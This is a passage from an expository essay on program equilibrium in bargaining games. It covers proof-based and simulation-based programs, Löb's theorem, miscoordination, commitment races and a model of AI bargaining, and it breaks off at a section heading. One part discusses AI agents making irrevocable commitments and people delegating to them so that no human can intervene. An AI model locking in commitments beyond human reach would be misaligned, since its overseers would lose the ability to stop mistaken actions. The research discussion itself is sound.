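The result depends on players being able to adjust their demands finely. If they can demand only whole numbers, every split of 98 units that gives each player at least 7 is an equilibrium. A player who demands one more unit raises the total from 98 to 99, which lowers the chance of agreement from 1 to 7/8, and only a player with fewer than 7 units would gain by taking that risk.

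The form of the uncertainty also matters. Anbarci, Rong and Roy, in *Random-Settlement Arbitration and the Generalized Nash Solution*, point out that real negotiators are not always unsure about the size of the pie. The paper's model instead includes a small chance that, when the two demands are incompatible, an arbiter steps in and imposes one of them. This chance is smaller the further apart the demands are, and the players believe that the arbiter favours player 1 with probability q. As arbitration becomes rarer, the equilibrium approaches the split (100q, 100 − 100q), given some conditions on how the chance varies. The limit is (50, 50) when q = 0.5 and (70, 30) when q = 0.7, even though the arbiter almost never steps in by then.

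None of these works applies smoothing to programs that read each other, so the following is an inference from their arguments. Smoothing does not seem to select a split in the program game. Take the same uncertain pie, and suppose both players submit a program that demands 59 for player 1 and 39 for player 2 if the two texts match, and 102 if they differ. The agreed demands add up to 98, so they are always compatible. If player 1 changed her text to ask for another 0.01 units, player 2's program would demand 102 and player 1 would lose all 59 units. Nash's argument compares the gain from a slightly higher demand with a slightly higher risk, but here any change to the text, however small, triggers the demand of 102.

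Making the reading of code uncertain doesn't narrow the range of divisions much either. Suppose the pie is 100 units, the agreed split is (60, 40), and each program's check of whether the texts match is wrong 1% of the time. Both checks are right in about 98% of plays, so the players average 58.8 and 39.2. If player 1 instead submits a constant program that demands 60, she gets it only when player 2's check is wrong, so she averages 0.6. She still has no reason to deviate, and the same reasoning applies to any split that gives both players a reasonable share.

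The players could instead write programs that punish gradually, so that a slightly higher demand led to a slightly higher risk of a clash. Something like Nash's reasoning would then apply, but nothing in the game makes the players choose such programs.

### Rubinstein's alternating offers

The other famous model that yields a single split is Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, in which the players take turns proposing. Player 1 proposes a division of the pie. If player 2 accepts, the game ends. If he rejects it, he makes a proposal in the next round, and so on without limit. A unit received one round later is worth only δ units now.

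Any split can be a Nash equilibrium outcome if both players always propose it and reject anything that gives them less, as Ray (2006) shows in *Binding Agreements I*. Suppose the split is (60, 40) and the discount factor δ is 0.95. Player 2's strategy requires him to reject an offer of 39. But if he rejects it, the best he can expect is 40 in the next round, which is worth only 38 now. His threat to reject 39 is not credible, so subgame perfection rules this equilibrium out.

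Only one split survives. Let M be the most and m the least that a proposer gets in any subgame perfect equilibrium. The other player will accept any offer above δM, since waiting a round to become the proposer cannot be worth more than that. The proposer can therefore count on at least 100 − δM. The other player will also refuse anything below δm, so the proposer cannot get more than 100 − δm. Together,

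m ≥ 100 − δM and M ≤ 100 − δm,

which implies M − m ≤ δ(M − m). Since δ is below 1, M and m must be equal, and both are 100/(1 + δ). With δ at 0.95, player 1 proposes about (51.3, 48.7) and player 2 accepts at once. As δ approaches 1, the split approaches (50, 50). If only player 2 is less patient, with a δ of 0.90, player 1 gets about 69.

This uniqueness can fail when a pie is divided only into whole units, as the pie of 100 is. Binmore and colleagues note that if a dollar can be divided only into whole cents and δ is above 0.99, every division is again a subgame perfect outcome. A player who expects 40 units in the next round values them at more than 39.6 now, so that player can credibly threaten to reject 39, and nobody can offer 39.7. Osborne and Rubinstein note that every efficient split is also subgame perfect if the players propose simultaneously in each round, because neither player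 can then force the other to choose between a worse agreement now and a better one later. Players in a program game also submit their programs simultaneously.

The main obstacle is commitment. Binmore and colleagues observe that if player 1 could commit herself to holding out for some share, player 2 could do no better than commit to holding out for the rest, and the indeterminacy would return. They set this case aside because they doubt that people can make such commitments, but in a program game players can make them by assumption. As a further inference, suppose each player submits a program to conduct the alternating offers. Each program agrees to (60, 40) in the first round if the two texts match and otherwise refuses every offer forever, so a player who changes the text gets nothing. Subgame perfection cannot remove this threat, since the players make no decisions after submitting their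 programs.

Some kinds of commitment don't restore the full range of splits. In *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015), both players can openly commit to a share before each round. Each commitment lasts only for that round and has a small cost that rises with the share. The game still has a single subgame perfect outcome. As the number of possible rounds grows and the cost shrinks, this outcome approaches Rubinstein's split with the shares swapped, or 48.7 for player 1 and 51.3 for player 2 when δ is 0.95. A matching program is a much stronger commitment because it lasts for the whole negotiation and depends on what the other side has committed to.

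Rubinstein's result could still apply before the programs are submitted. If the owners took turns proposing a program for both to submit, and could not commit themselves at that stage, their impatience would determine the split and the programs would only enforce it.

### What is the theorem good for?

Both models, like many others, get a single split by specifying more about the negotiation than the program game does. In *Sixty-Seven Years of the Nash Program*, Serrano (2020) counts 69 papers since 2006 on deriving bargaining solutions from explicit procedures, and different procedures lead to different solutions. Tennenholtz's theorem specifies very little beyond simultaneous submission and readable code, so it provides little basis for selecting one split over another.

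The theorem can refute claims that a particular split could not last. For example, (99, 1) can last between programs that read each other, even though player 2 can see how badly he is doing and rewrite his program. If player 1 has submitted the text for (99, 1), player 2 would lose his one unit by rewriting. Every split can last in the pie game, but in the dilemma above only those that give each player at least 2 can.

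The theorem has almost no predictive power. Osborne and Rubinstein make the same point about repeated games, where the set of equilibrium outcomes is so large "that the notion of equilibrium lacks predictive power". They consider the strategies that folk theorems uncover more valuable than the list of possible payoffs. Likewise, the useful discovery about programs is that a short one can make an agreement self-enforcing.

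The theorem also doesn't determine which program a player should submit, because each player has to choose one before knowing what the other has written.

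## Do the results survive when the programs are not identical?

Two players who both want (60, 40) can still end up with nothing if their programs require identical text and differ by a stray space. Oesterheld gives another example in his interview with Filan. One program says to cooperate if the texts are equal and otherwise defect, while the other says to defect if the texts differ and otherwise cooperate. These instructions are equivalent, but the texts differ, so both programs defect.

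Each author could add a list of other texts to accept. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this brittle, because somebody has to know all the acceptable programs in advance. They and others have looked instead for programs that respond to the other program's behaviour, however it is written. Some search for a proof about that behaviour, and others run the other program to see what it does. Most of this research concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the demand programs below are adaptations.

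### Demanding 60 only with a proof

A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference. Barasz and colleagues use Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Numbers can encode programs, so arithmetic can prove statements about what a program will output. Their program FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the other program cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. For the split (60, 40), the counterparts in the demand game are these:

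```
Player 1's program:
IF there is a proof that the other program demands at most 40 against this one
THEN demand 60
ELSE demand 100.
```

Player 2's program:
IF there is a proof that the other program demands at most 60 against this one
THEN demand 40
ELSE demand 100.
```

In the Prisoner's Dilemma version, both programs cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft. It is natural to expect both proof searches to fail, because they look circular. Player 1's program needs a proof about player 2's demand, which depends on whether there is a proof about player 1's demand. Critch and colleagues put the Prisoner's Dilemma version to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, who had around five minutes to discuss it in small groups. About 95% guessed that the search would run out and the program would defect.

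The reason is Löb's theorem. If a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P itself. A system can't prove most statements of this form about itself, though people tend to take them for granted. For example, let P be "0 = 1". Proving "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" would amount to proving that the system never proves 0 = 1, and so that it is consistent. Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, and Löb's theorem generalises his result.

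The theorem is useful here because these programs act on proofs, so a proof that they will agree makes them agree. Barasz and colleagues give the argument for two separately written FairBots, and it also applies to dividing the pie. Let A be the statement that player 1's program demands at most 60, and let B be the statement that player 2's program demands at most 40.

1. If B is provable, player 1's program demands 60, so A is true. This follows from its code.
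2. If A is provable, player 2's program demands 40, so B is true. This follows from the other code.
3. If "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable.
4. So if "A and B" is provable, "A and B" is true.
5. The system can carry out steps 1 to 4 itself. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove "A and B".
6. Both searches succeed, and the programs demand 60 and 40.

Critch and colleagues also outline why Löb's theorem holds. Applied to the pie, their outline begins with the sentence "If this sentence is provable, the programs demand 60 and 40." Suppose the sentence is provable. The system can then also prove that it is provable, and together these give a proof that the programs demand 60 and 40. Both searches succeed because of that proof, so the programs make those demands. This shows that if the sentence is provable, the programs demand 60 and 40. That is what the sentence states,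 so the reasoning proves the sentence, and the demands follow.

The pair is also an equilibrium. Player 1's program demands 60 if there is a proof that player 2's program demands at most 40, and otherwise it demands 100. As long as the proof system proves nothing false, player 2 can't get more than 40 with any program, and player 1 similarly can't get more than 60. Unlike the matching program, player 1's program also demands 60 against a constant program that demands the agreed 40.

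The six steps do not depend on spacing or on the programming language. Barasz and colleagues note that two FairBots can even use different formal systems, if both systems can prove everything provable in some common system that is strong enough for the argument.

However, the outcome depends heavily on what each program tries to prove. Suppose each program makes its agreed demand unless it finds a proof that the other will demand too much. Both programs then demand 100 and the players get nothing, even though this rule seems friendlier because it gives the other side the benefit of the doubt. A proof that both programs will demand 100 would make both demand 100, so such a proof exists by Löb's theorem. Critch and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two programs that cooperate unless they find a proof of defection both defect. Filan describes the choice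 of rule as a choice between a good self-fulfilling prophecy and a bad one.

### Can a real program search for proofs?

No program can check every possible proof in finite time, so a usable version has to stop at some maximum proof length. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for such limited searches in 2019. Two programs with different limits still reach agreement if both limits are large enough. A program limited to proofs of ten characters could not even prove that a program that always demands 40 will demand 40, so it would demand 100 against that program. Critch and colleagues expect a billion characters to be ample to prove a fact this simple.

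Searching for a proof is slow if the program tries every string in alphabetical order, since the time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. But the program's author can choose the order, and if the right proof comes first, both programs finish in a fraction of a second. Critch and colleagues conjecture that ordinary computers could run such programs with existing proof software, though they leave this as an open problem.

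A more serious limitation is that the search has to be able to verify that player 2's program demands at most 40. If the code is too complicated for that, player 1's program may demand 100 even when player 2's program does demand at most 40. Cooper and colleagues point out that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible. Filan and Oesterheld both read the proofs partly as a metaphor for well-founded beliefs about the other side, though Filan is not sure that an equivalent of Löb's theorem holds for beliefs.

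A later forum post, *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, uses a simpler lemma by James Payor, so the argument no longer needs a sentence that refers to itself. In the pie game, each program would make its agreed demand if it could prove the conditional "if agreement is provable, then agreement happens". Suppose agreement is provable. The conditional is then provable too, because a conditional is true whenever its second half is. Both programs therefore make their agreed demands, and agreement happens. This reasoning proves the conditional, so both programs can prove it and they make their agreed demands.

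### What if the targets differ?

The two programs above have different code but aim at the same split. Suppose instead that player 2's author aims for (70, 30), so his program demands 30 if there is a proof that player 1 demands at most 70. Player 1's program still demands 60 if player 2's demand is provably at most 40. The demand of 60 is within the 70 that player 2's program allows, and the demand of 30 is within the 40 that player 1's program allows. The same six steps therefore lead to (60, 30), with 10 units unclaimed.

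If player 2's program aims for 50 instead, it needs a proof that player 1's program demands at most 50. No such proof exists, because player 1's program only ever demands 60 or 100. Player 1's program needs a proof that player 2's program demands at most 40, but that program only ever demands 50 or 100, so this proof doesn't exist either and both programs demand 100.

| Player 1's program | Player 2's program | Split |
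|---|---|---|
| 60 if the other provably demands at most 40 | 40 if the other provably demands at most 60 | (60, 40) |
| 60 if the other provably demands at most 40 | 30 if the other provably demands at most 70 | (60, 30) |
| 60 if the other provably demands at most 40 | 50 if the other provably demands at most 50 | (0, 0) |
| 30 if the other provably demands at most 30 | 30 if the other provably demands at most 30 | (30, 30) |

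The words "at most" matter, because if each program required a proof that the other demands exactly the remainder, targets of 60 and 30 would also clash.

The split (60, 30) is an agreement but not an equilibrium, because either author could raise their program's target by 10 and get the extra units. When each program allows the other side everything it doesn't demand for itself, choosing a target is just like choosing a demand in the ordinary game.

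In the last row, each program allows the other only 30, so the wasteful split (30, 30) is an equilibrium. If one player asks for more, the other's program demands 100. Randomising doesn't help, because a program that sometimes demands 70 cannot be proved to demand at most 30. With suitable limits, proof-based programs can sustain all 5,151 splits that matching programs can.

Mennen (2017), in *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma*, extends proof-based programs to other games and gives them a less severe fallback. Each program targets an outcome that is better for everyone than some equilibrium of the original game, and plays that equilibrium if it finds no proof that the others will do their part. In the pie game, the fallback could be the equilibrium in which both players randomise between 30 and 70 and average 30 each. If one program then targets (60, 40) and the other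 (50, 50), the players average 30 each instead of getting nothing. However, no split can give a player less than 30, since that player would do better to trigger the fallback. A clash now does less harm, but the programmers still have to pick the same improvement to avoid one.

### Running the other program

Instead of proving what the other program will demand, a program can run it and see, but two programs that do this to each other never finish. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids the endless loop by making the program sometimes act without running the other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, his program cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the other program with his own as the opponent and copies the result. He compares this to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

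For the split (60, 40), with ε at 1%, player 1's program could be this:

```
With probability 1%, demand 60.
Otherwise, run the other program against this one.
IF it demands at most 40 THEN demand 60 ELSE demand 100.
```

Player 2's program is the same with 40 and 60 swapped. Each simulated program usually starts another simulation, but eventually, after 99 simulations on average, one takes the 1% branch and makes its agreed demand. The program that simulated it finds that demand acceptable and makes its own agreed demand, and so does each earlier program in the chain. The outcome is always (60, 40). It is an equilibrium because player 1's program never demands less than 60, so player 2 can't get more than 40.

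The same holds for every efficient split, and a simulation-based program only has to run the other's code, without proving anything about it. Wasteful splits are harder to sustain. For the split (t, t), with t below 50, each program demands t with probability ε. Otherwise it runs the other program and demands t if the simulated demand is at most t, or 100 if it is more.

Take t = 30, and suppose that player 1 submits a program that demands 70 one time in eight and 30 otherwise. Player 2's program runs hers and sees a demand of 30 seven times in eight. But when her program then makes its real demand, it draws a new random number, so the real demand may differ from the simulated one. Ignoring the 1% branch, she averages

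7/8 × (7/8 × 30 + 1/8 × 70) = 30.625,

which is more than the 30 she would get by sticking to the agreement.

In general, if she demands 100 − t with probability q and t otherwise, she averages about

(1 − q) × (t + q(100 − 2t)).

For small q, she gains about (100 − 2t)q from the higher demands and loses about tq from the punishments, which mostly fall on plays in which she demanded only t. Deviating is therefore profitable if 100 − 2t is greater than t, which means t is below 33⅓. So a share of 33 is unstable and a share of 34 is stable.

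For unequal shares, the same calculation shows that any unclaimed part of the pie must be smaller than the smaller share. With ε at 1%, these programs can sustain 1,685 of the 5,151 splits, including all 101 efficient ones, which leave nothing unclaimed. The players can still average 30 each by randomising, but unlike proof-based programs, these programs can't guarantee (30, 30) every time.

### Shared and private random numbers

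Simulating the opponent twice would detect rare deviations almost twice as often. But if both programs did this, each simulation would usually start two more. Cooper and colleagues calculate that the process has only about a 1% chance of ever finishing when ε is 1%, so they look for a better design.

In one version, both programs receive the same list of random numbers, and the position of the first number below ε determines a time step. At the first time step, a program makes its agreed demand without simulating anything. At a later step, it simulates both programs at every earlier step and responds to the whole history, as a player in a repeated game would. It places the simulated programs at earlier steps by removing numbers from the start of the list before passing it on. If the programs run every simulation from scratch, they finish with probability 1, but their average running time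 is infinite. Storing and reusing simulation results makes the average finite.

With a shared list of random numbers, a deviator can't count on behaving well in the simulation and badly in reality. If player 1's program uses the shared numbers to determine when it demands 70, the simulated program demands 70 in the same cases. If her program uses private random numbers instead, the simulation returns a warning symbol in place of a demand, and player 2's program can punish that.

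For (30, 30), a program that always demands 70 succeeds only at the first time step, so it averages 70ε, which is at most 30 when ε is at most 3/7. This matches the condition in the repeated pie game that the discount factor be at least 4/7. Cooper and colleagues prove that, for a small enough ε, such programs can sustain any feasible payoffs that give every player strictly more than their minmax payoff, including payoffs that need a shared coin. In the pie game, this covers all 4,950 splits in which both players get at least 1 unit.

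Without the shared list, looking at more of the history doesn't help. A deviating program can base its decision on a single private number that stays the same throughout its simulated history. That history then contains only demands of 30 or only demands of 70, so it gives the other program no more information than one simulation would. Cooper and colleagues find that when such a deviation happens with probability q, it can be detected with probability at most q, so the threshold of 33⅓ remains.

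They also prove a limit for all programs that use the other's code only by running it, provided that the programs don't refuse to halt as a punishment. Without shared random numbers, a program at any given depth of nested simulation can detect only deviations that occur at smaller depths. Suppose the agreed split is (30, 30) and player 1 demands 70 whenever her program's depth is at least n. If this happens with probability x, and player 2's program detects it with probability y, she averages

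(1 − y) × (30 + 40x).

To stop her from gaining, y must be at least 40x/(30 + 40x).

At the smallest depth, x = 1. Player 2's program must then be deeper than this in at least 4/7 of plays, or 57%. But player 2 could deviate in exactly those plays, so player 1's program must be deeper still in at least 43%. The next requirement is 37% for player 2, and the sequence continues down towards 25% without falling below it. However large the depth, at least a quarter of plays would have to exceed it, which is impossible if the programs always finish. For shares of 34, the sequence shrinks to zero and there is no such obstacle.

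Cooper and colleagues illustrate the limit with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. Up to two pirates can defect and take 14 each, leaving nothing for the others. But if two pirates hire a lawyer, everybody gets 9 whatever the third does. Suppose the first pirate defects three times in four, and each of the others detects this independently three times in four. If they respond by hiring lawyers, the punishment works only when both detect it, and the first pirate averages 10.75. If they respond by defecting, the first pirate averages about 10.66. Simulation can therefore sustain 10 each only with shared random numbers.

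The results survive more easily in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version where a player either takes 1 unit or gives the other 3, a player who defects with probability q gains q units and loses 3(1 − ε)q when the other program copies the defection. Defecting brings no net gain for any q as long as ε is at most 2/3. The gain and the punishment are additive in this game, whereas in the pie game the value of a demand depends on the other player's simultaneous demand. For additive games, Cooper and colleagues prove that private random numbers are enough to sustain all payoffs that are feasible without a shared coin and strictly above the minmax.

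### Can a proof-based program agree with a simulation-based one?

Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, shows that the proof-based and simulation-based programs cooperate with each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The matching program defects against both. The same reasoning works for the pie. Suppose player 1 submits the proof-based program for (60, 40) and player 2 submits the simulation-based one. If there is a proof that player 2's program always demands 40, player 1's program demands 60. If player 1's program demands 60, player 2's program demands 40 whether or not it runs the simulation. So a proof that player 2's program always demands 40 would make that statement true, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

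In Oesterheld's note, PrudentBot and the simulation-based program cooperate only if PrudentBot allows its opponent to cooperate occasionally with a program that always defects. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to defect against programs that always cooperate, whereas FairBot cooperates with them needlessly. PrudentBot therefore checks that its opponent would defect against a constant defector, but the simulation-based program cooperates with probability ε even then.

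An author can therefore change the layout, the programming language and even the method of checking without losing the agreement, but changing the target can break it. If player 1's program aims for 60 and player 2's for 50, they clash whichever kind of program each player submits, because neither makes a demand that the other accepts.

Writing several acceptable splits into each program doesn't reliably help either. Suppose player 1's program demands 70 if there is a proof that the other demands at most 30. Failing that, it demands 60 if there is a proof that the other demands at most 40, and otherwise it demands 100. Player 2's program works similarly, checking first whether it can demand 40 and then whether it can demand 30. Both programs allow for (60, 40) and (70, 30), but with unlimited proof searches they demand 60 and 30.

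Löb's theorem still provides a proof that the demands are at most 70 and 40. But player 2's program demands 40 only if it finds a proof that player 1's program demands at most 60, and hence that player 1's first search fails. Since an inconsistent system proves everything, a proof that a search fails would also prove the system consistent. By Gödel's theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Player 2's program therefore falls back on 30. Player 1's program falls back on 60 for the same reason, and 10 units go to waste.

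## Why can agents that read each other's code still fail to agree?

If player 1 submits the matching program for (60, 40) and player 2 submits the one for (50, 50), both get nothing, though both would have preferred either split. This can happen because the players choose their programs without seeing each other's choice, even though the programs can then read each other.

Agents can still fail to agree when each uses a program that belongs to an efficient equilibrium, but not to the same one. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this miscoordination. They point out that earlier research on program games studied the equilibria but not the failure to reach one.

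Players can fail to coordinate even when they choose carefully. Suppose each player knows that the other will submit one of these two texts and considers both equally likely. Player 1 would average 30 units with the text for (60, 40) and 25 with the text for (50, 50), so she submits the text for (60, 40). Player 2 would average 20 units with the text for (60, 40) and 25 with the text for (50, 50), so he submits the text for (50, 50), and the two clash. The same happens whenever both players put the chance that the other submits the text for (50, 50) between 4/9 and 6/11.

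### The case for a rigid program

A more flexible program looks like the obvious remedy. Since it can read the other program, it can check whether that program will ever change its demand, and give way if not:

```
IF the other program is a constant program that demands 99 or less
THEN demand what it leaves
ELSE demand 50.
```

Two copies of this yielding program split the pie (50, 50), and against a program that always demands 60, it takes the remaining 40. But a player who expects to face the yielding program does best by submitting a program that always demands 99, so a pair of yielding programs is not an equilibrium.

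Demanding 99 benefits player 1 only because the other program can read the demand. In the ordinary demand game, player 2 can't see player 1's demand, so he can't lower his own in response. In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (2024), Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton warn that transparency might make aggressive commitments more attractive by making them more credible.

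Of course, player 1 doesn't know whether she will meet a yielding program. Suppose she thinks that player 2's program yields with probability q and otherwise demands 50 whatever it reads. If she demands 50, she gets 50 in either case. If she demands 90, she gets 90 when his program yields and nothing when it doesn't, which is 90q on average. Demanding 90 is better when

90q > 50, or q > 5/9.

If she puts the chance at 60%, she expects 54 units from demanding 90. If player 2 believes the same about her, he also demands 90, and both get nothing.

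Lowering a demand from 90 to 60 does not make it safer, because both clash with a fixed demand of 50. The demand of 60 also brings in less when the other side yields, so it is worth making only if q is above 5/6.

Player 1 also can't avoid the gamble by writing a program that demands 90 from yielding programs and 50 from all others. That program isn't constant, so the yielding program would demand 50 against it, and their demands would be incompatible. To get 90 units from a yielding program, she has to submit a program that demands 90 even when the other program won't yield.

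### Best replies to mistaken beliefs

Two players who gamble like this and clash are not in a program equilibrium, since either would have gained by submitting something else. But each did the best they could given what they believed. DiGiovanni and colleagues describe such cases with a concept from a 1995 paper by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. In a subjective equilibrium, each player's program is best given that player's beliefs about the other, and the beliefs may be wrong. If β₁ is the probability that player 1 assigns to each program player 2 might submit, her program p₁ must maximise

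E[U₁(p₁, p₂)], with p₂ drawn from β₁,

and the same must hold for player 2 with his own beliefs β₂. This is a much weaker condition than program equilibrium, as DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge, because it puts no limits on what the players may believe.

Their example is the Scheduling Game. Two people each have an AI assistant, and the assistants must settle on one of three time slots for a meeting. If they choose different slots, there is no meeting. The payoffs, player 1's first, are these:

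| | Player 2: slot 1 | Player 2: slot 2 | Player 2: slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: slot 1 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: slot 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: slot 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Player 1 likes slot 1 best and player 2 likes slot 2 best, but both would rather meet in any slot than not at all. Player 1 expects that player 2 will probably submit this program:

```
IF the other program's text is "always slot 1"
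THEN choose slot 1
ELSE choose slot 2.
```

It is reasonable to expect this program from player 2, because it gets him his favourite slot with anyone who will accept it and still gets him a meeting with a program that always chooses slot 1. Player 1's best reply is "always slot 1", which gives her 3.

She doesn't have to be very sure of this. Suppose she thinks player 2 submits the program above with probability q and "always slot 2" otherwise. If she submits "always slot 1", she averages 3q. If she submits any other text, both of his possible programs choose slot 2, so she gets at most 1. Insisting on slot 1 is therefore better when q is above 1/3.

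If player 2 has the corresponding beliefs about player 1, he submits "always slot 2". One assistant chooses slot 1 and the other chooses slot 2, so nobody meets. If both players had submitted the accommodating program instead, neither program would have found the text it was checking for, so player 1's would still have chosen slot 1 and player 2's slot 2. Slot 3 would have been better for both, and programs might renegotiate to an outcome like this after a clash.

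Two agents can clash even if neither reasoned badly. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni, 2023) distinguishes strategies that are optimal ex post, meaning that they turn out best, from those that are optimal ex ante, meaning best given what the agent knew when choosing. A clash is always bad ex post for both sides, but each side's choice may still have been optimal ex ante. Both players know every number in the table, so the clash doesn't depend on bluffing or on hidden information about what each side wants, which are common explanations for conflict that hurts both sides.

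### Why not promise to back down?

The programs could back down only if their demands clash. Suppose player 2's program demands 60 at first, but lowers its demand to whatever player 1 leaves if the two demands are incompatible. Player 2 seems to lose nothing by backing down, since it would otherwise get 0.

But player 1 has an incentive to add a clause to her program that demands more from any program that lowers its demand after a clash, as DiGiovanni notes in *Taboo "equilibrium"* (2026). Suppose her program demands 99 units from such programs, but only 40 from a program that always demands 60. Player 2 then gets 1 unit if his program would lower its demand after a clash, and 60 if it always demands 60.

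On the other hand, she may have submitted a constant program that demands 60. Backing down would then bring player 2 40 units, while insisting on 60 would bring him nothing. Let r be the probability he gives to the program with the extra clause. He averages 60r if he is rigid and

r + 40(1 − r) = 40 − 39r

if he backs down. Being rigid is better when r is above 40/99, or about 40%.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group where DiGiovanni works, makes the same point about AI systems in its *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026). Two AIs might each be able to commit to demanding 60%, but drop that commitment if they verify that the other has made an incompatible one. Each might still prefer an unconditional commitment, because it expects others to exploit one that it would revoke. Renegotiation programs are designed to avoid this problem by withholding the fallback from a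 player who raises their demand to exploit it.

### What if one player goes first?

So far both players have submitted their programs at the same time. If player 2 reads player 1's program before submitting her own, she can take 99 units with a constant demand, so each player wants their own program to be fixed first.

Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) describes the result as a race. The usual illustration is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other can only swerve or crash. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

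Being first in such a race depends on how little an agent knows about the other's commitments when it makes its own, and not strictly on clock time. If one agent commits on Monday and the other commits on Friday without knowing about it, the first commitment doesn't influence the second. An agent therefore wins by committing before it finds out much about the other side, which is also when it is most likely to commit to something foolish. Kokotajlo observes that the agents would do better collectively if they all learned more before committing, but that each does better individually by committing early.

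The argument concerns agents that consider only the expected consequences of their actions, not how a situation came about. Such an agent accepts the last of 100 units even if the other side demanded 99 because it expected the agent to accept. An agent that refused on principle would make that demand unprofitable, provided the other side knew about the refusal in time. But refusing on principle is also a commitment, and there is the same reason to make it early. Two agents that both resolve to resist bullying may also disagree about what counts as bullying.

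One objection is that brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo replies that a program can be bound by altering its code, whereas people are bad at binding themselves. For example, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to threaten as a toddler to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but fortunately she could not make the threat irrevocable. Kokotajlo presents these claims as tentative and is not certain that the problem is big.

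Such a commitment is credible only to the extent that nobody can call it off. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that this gives people a reason to delegate to AI agents and give up the power to intervene. If the commitment is then mistaken, or a false alarm triggers it, no human can stop it.

Committing first helps an agent only if the other side can verify the commitment before making its own. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, with a delay before the other can verify the lock. If the delay is an hour, and one AI locks in its demand at noon and the other at half past twelve, neither can verify the other's lock before making its own, and the demands add up to 120%. With a long enough delay, players who move one after the other are in the same position as players who submit their programs simultaneously.

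### Commitments before the bargaining starts

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) combines delays, early commitments and deliberate ignorance in one verbal model. The model centers on a time T, the first moment when both agents know which single program each has committed to. After T, each agent credibly reports its demands and what it will do if bargaining fails, such as leaving the resource alone or fighting over it. The agents then either agree on compatible demands or lock in incompatible ones and carry out their fallback policies.

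Agents make most of their strategic choices before T. An agent can commit to something, open or close a channel through which it learns about the other's commitments, or prepare, for instance by thinking longer or developing better ways to commit. It can choose its program one part at a time. For example, it might commit never to accept less than 50 units and leave everything else open, or hand its remaining decisions to a successor trained to follow certain principles.

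Partial commitments let an agent that still knows little make an early claim and settle the details later, but agents that use them can still fail to agree. If player 1 has ruled out anything below 50 and player 2 has ruled out anything below 60, no program that either writes later can bring about an agreement.

A player can discourage the other from rushing to commit by closing an information channel. Suppose player 1 can't yet credibly commit to the sophisticated program she has in mind. Player 2 might use the delay to commit to a demand of 90, which is worth doing only if he expects her to see it and adapt. If she closes the channel until her program is ready, he gains nothing by rushing. DiGiovanni concedes that this is risky, because player 2 might do the same, and then both would again have to choose without seeing the other's commitment.

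Even a player who can read the other's program may decide not to. In *Taboo "equilibrium"*, DiGiovanni imagines a trusted server where player 1 has registered her program and player 2 can read it before committing to his own. But her program may be able to detect whether he has read it, and she has a reason to make it demand more if he has, because a player who looks is probably prepared to adapt to what he finds.

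Suppose Player 2 expects Player 1's program to demand 90 from anyone who has looked. If he looks, he gets 10 units for certain. If he commits to a demand of 50 without looking, he gets 50 if her program leaves him that much and nothing if it doesn't. Not looking is better on average if he thinks the chance of compatible demands is above 1/5, though a player who strongly dislikes risk might still look. Player 1 doesn't need a program that detects whether he has looked, because she could watch the server and lock in a high demand as soon as he has used it.

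This makes precise the claim that waiting reduces bargaining power. The claim depends on player 2's belief about how many programs penalise looking. If he thought few did, he would read her program and choose a compatible demand.

The model makes some strong assumptions. All commitments are fully credible, neither agent has private information, and only two agents interact at a time, so reputation plays no explicit part. But the model does not require the agents to commit simultaneously, read each other's full source code or maximise expected payoffs, and their abilities may change over time. DiGiovanni also does not assume that they reach an equilibrium.

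### Should theorists expect an equilibrium?

Game theorists usually predict that rational players will reach a Nash equilibrium. DiGiovanni considers this a very strong assumption when the strategies are programs. There are so many possible programs that each agent will be unsure which one the other has chosen. The server example also gives them a reason to stay unsure, since an agent that learned enough to make an equilibrium likely might end up in one that is worse for it.

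DiGiovanni argues that past behaviour may be a poor guide to the current bargain, even though agents can learn about each other from experience and, in some theorems, rational players who keep interacting come to play an equilibrium. Player 2's earlier choices reflected what he then believed about other people's strategies, and he has probably revised those beliefs since. The earlier bargains may also have had much lower stakes. Player 1 could draw several quite different forecasts from the same record.

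She might instead try to predict him by asking what she would do in his place. That works if there is only one rational way to play, but the pie game has many defensible demands. DiGiovanni thinks it more realistic to expect several clusters of rational agents, with agents accurately predicting only others in their own cluster. People often depart from equilibrium even in games far simpler than a choice among programs.

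DiGiovanni would rather theorists treat the other player's program like any other uncertain fact and ask which beliefs about it are plausible. This makes prediction harder, since someone has to defend those beliefs. But giving up the equilibrium assumption loses little in the pie game, because the assumption doesn't narrow down the split and it hides clashes between players who would both have preferred to agree.

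### The view that capable agents would coordinate

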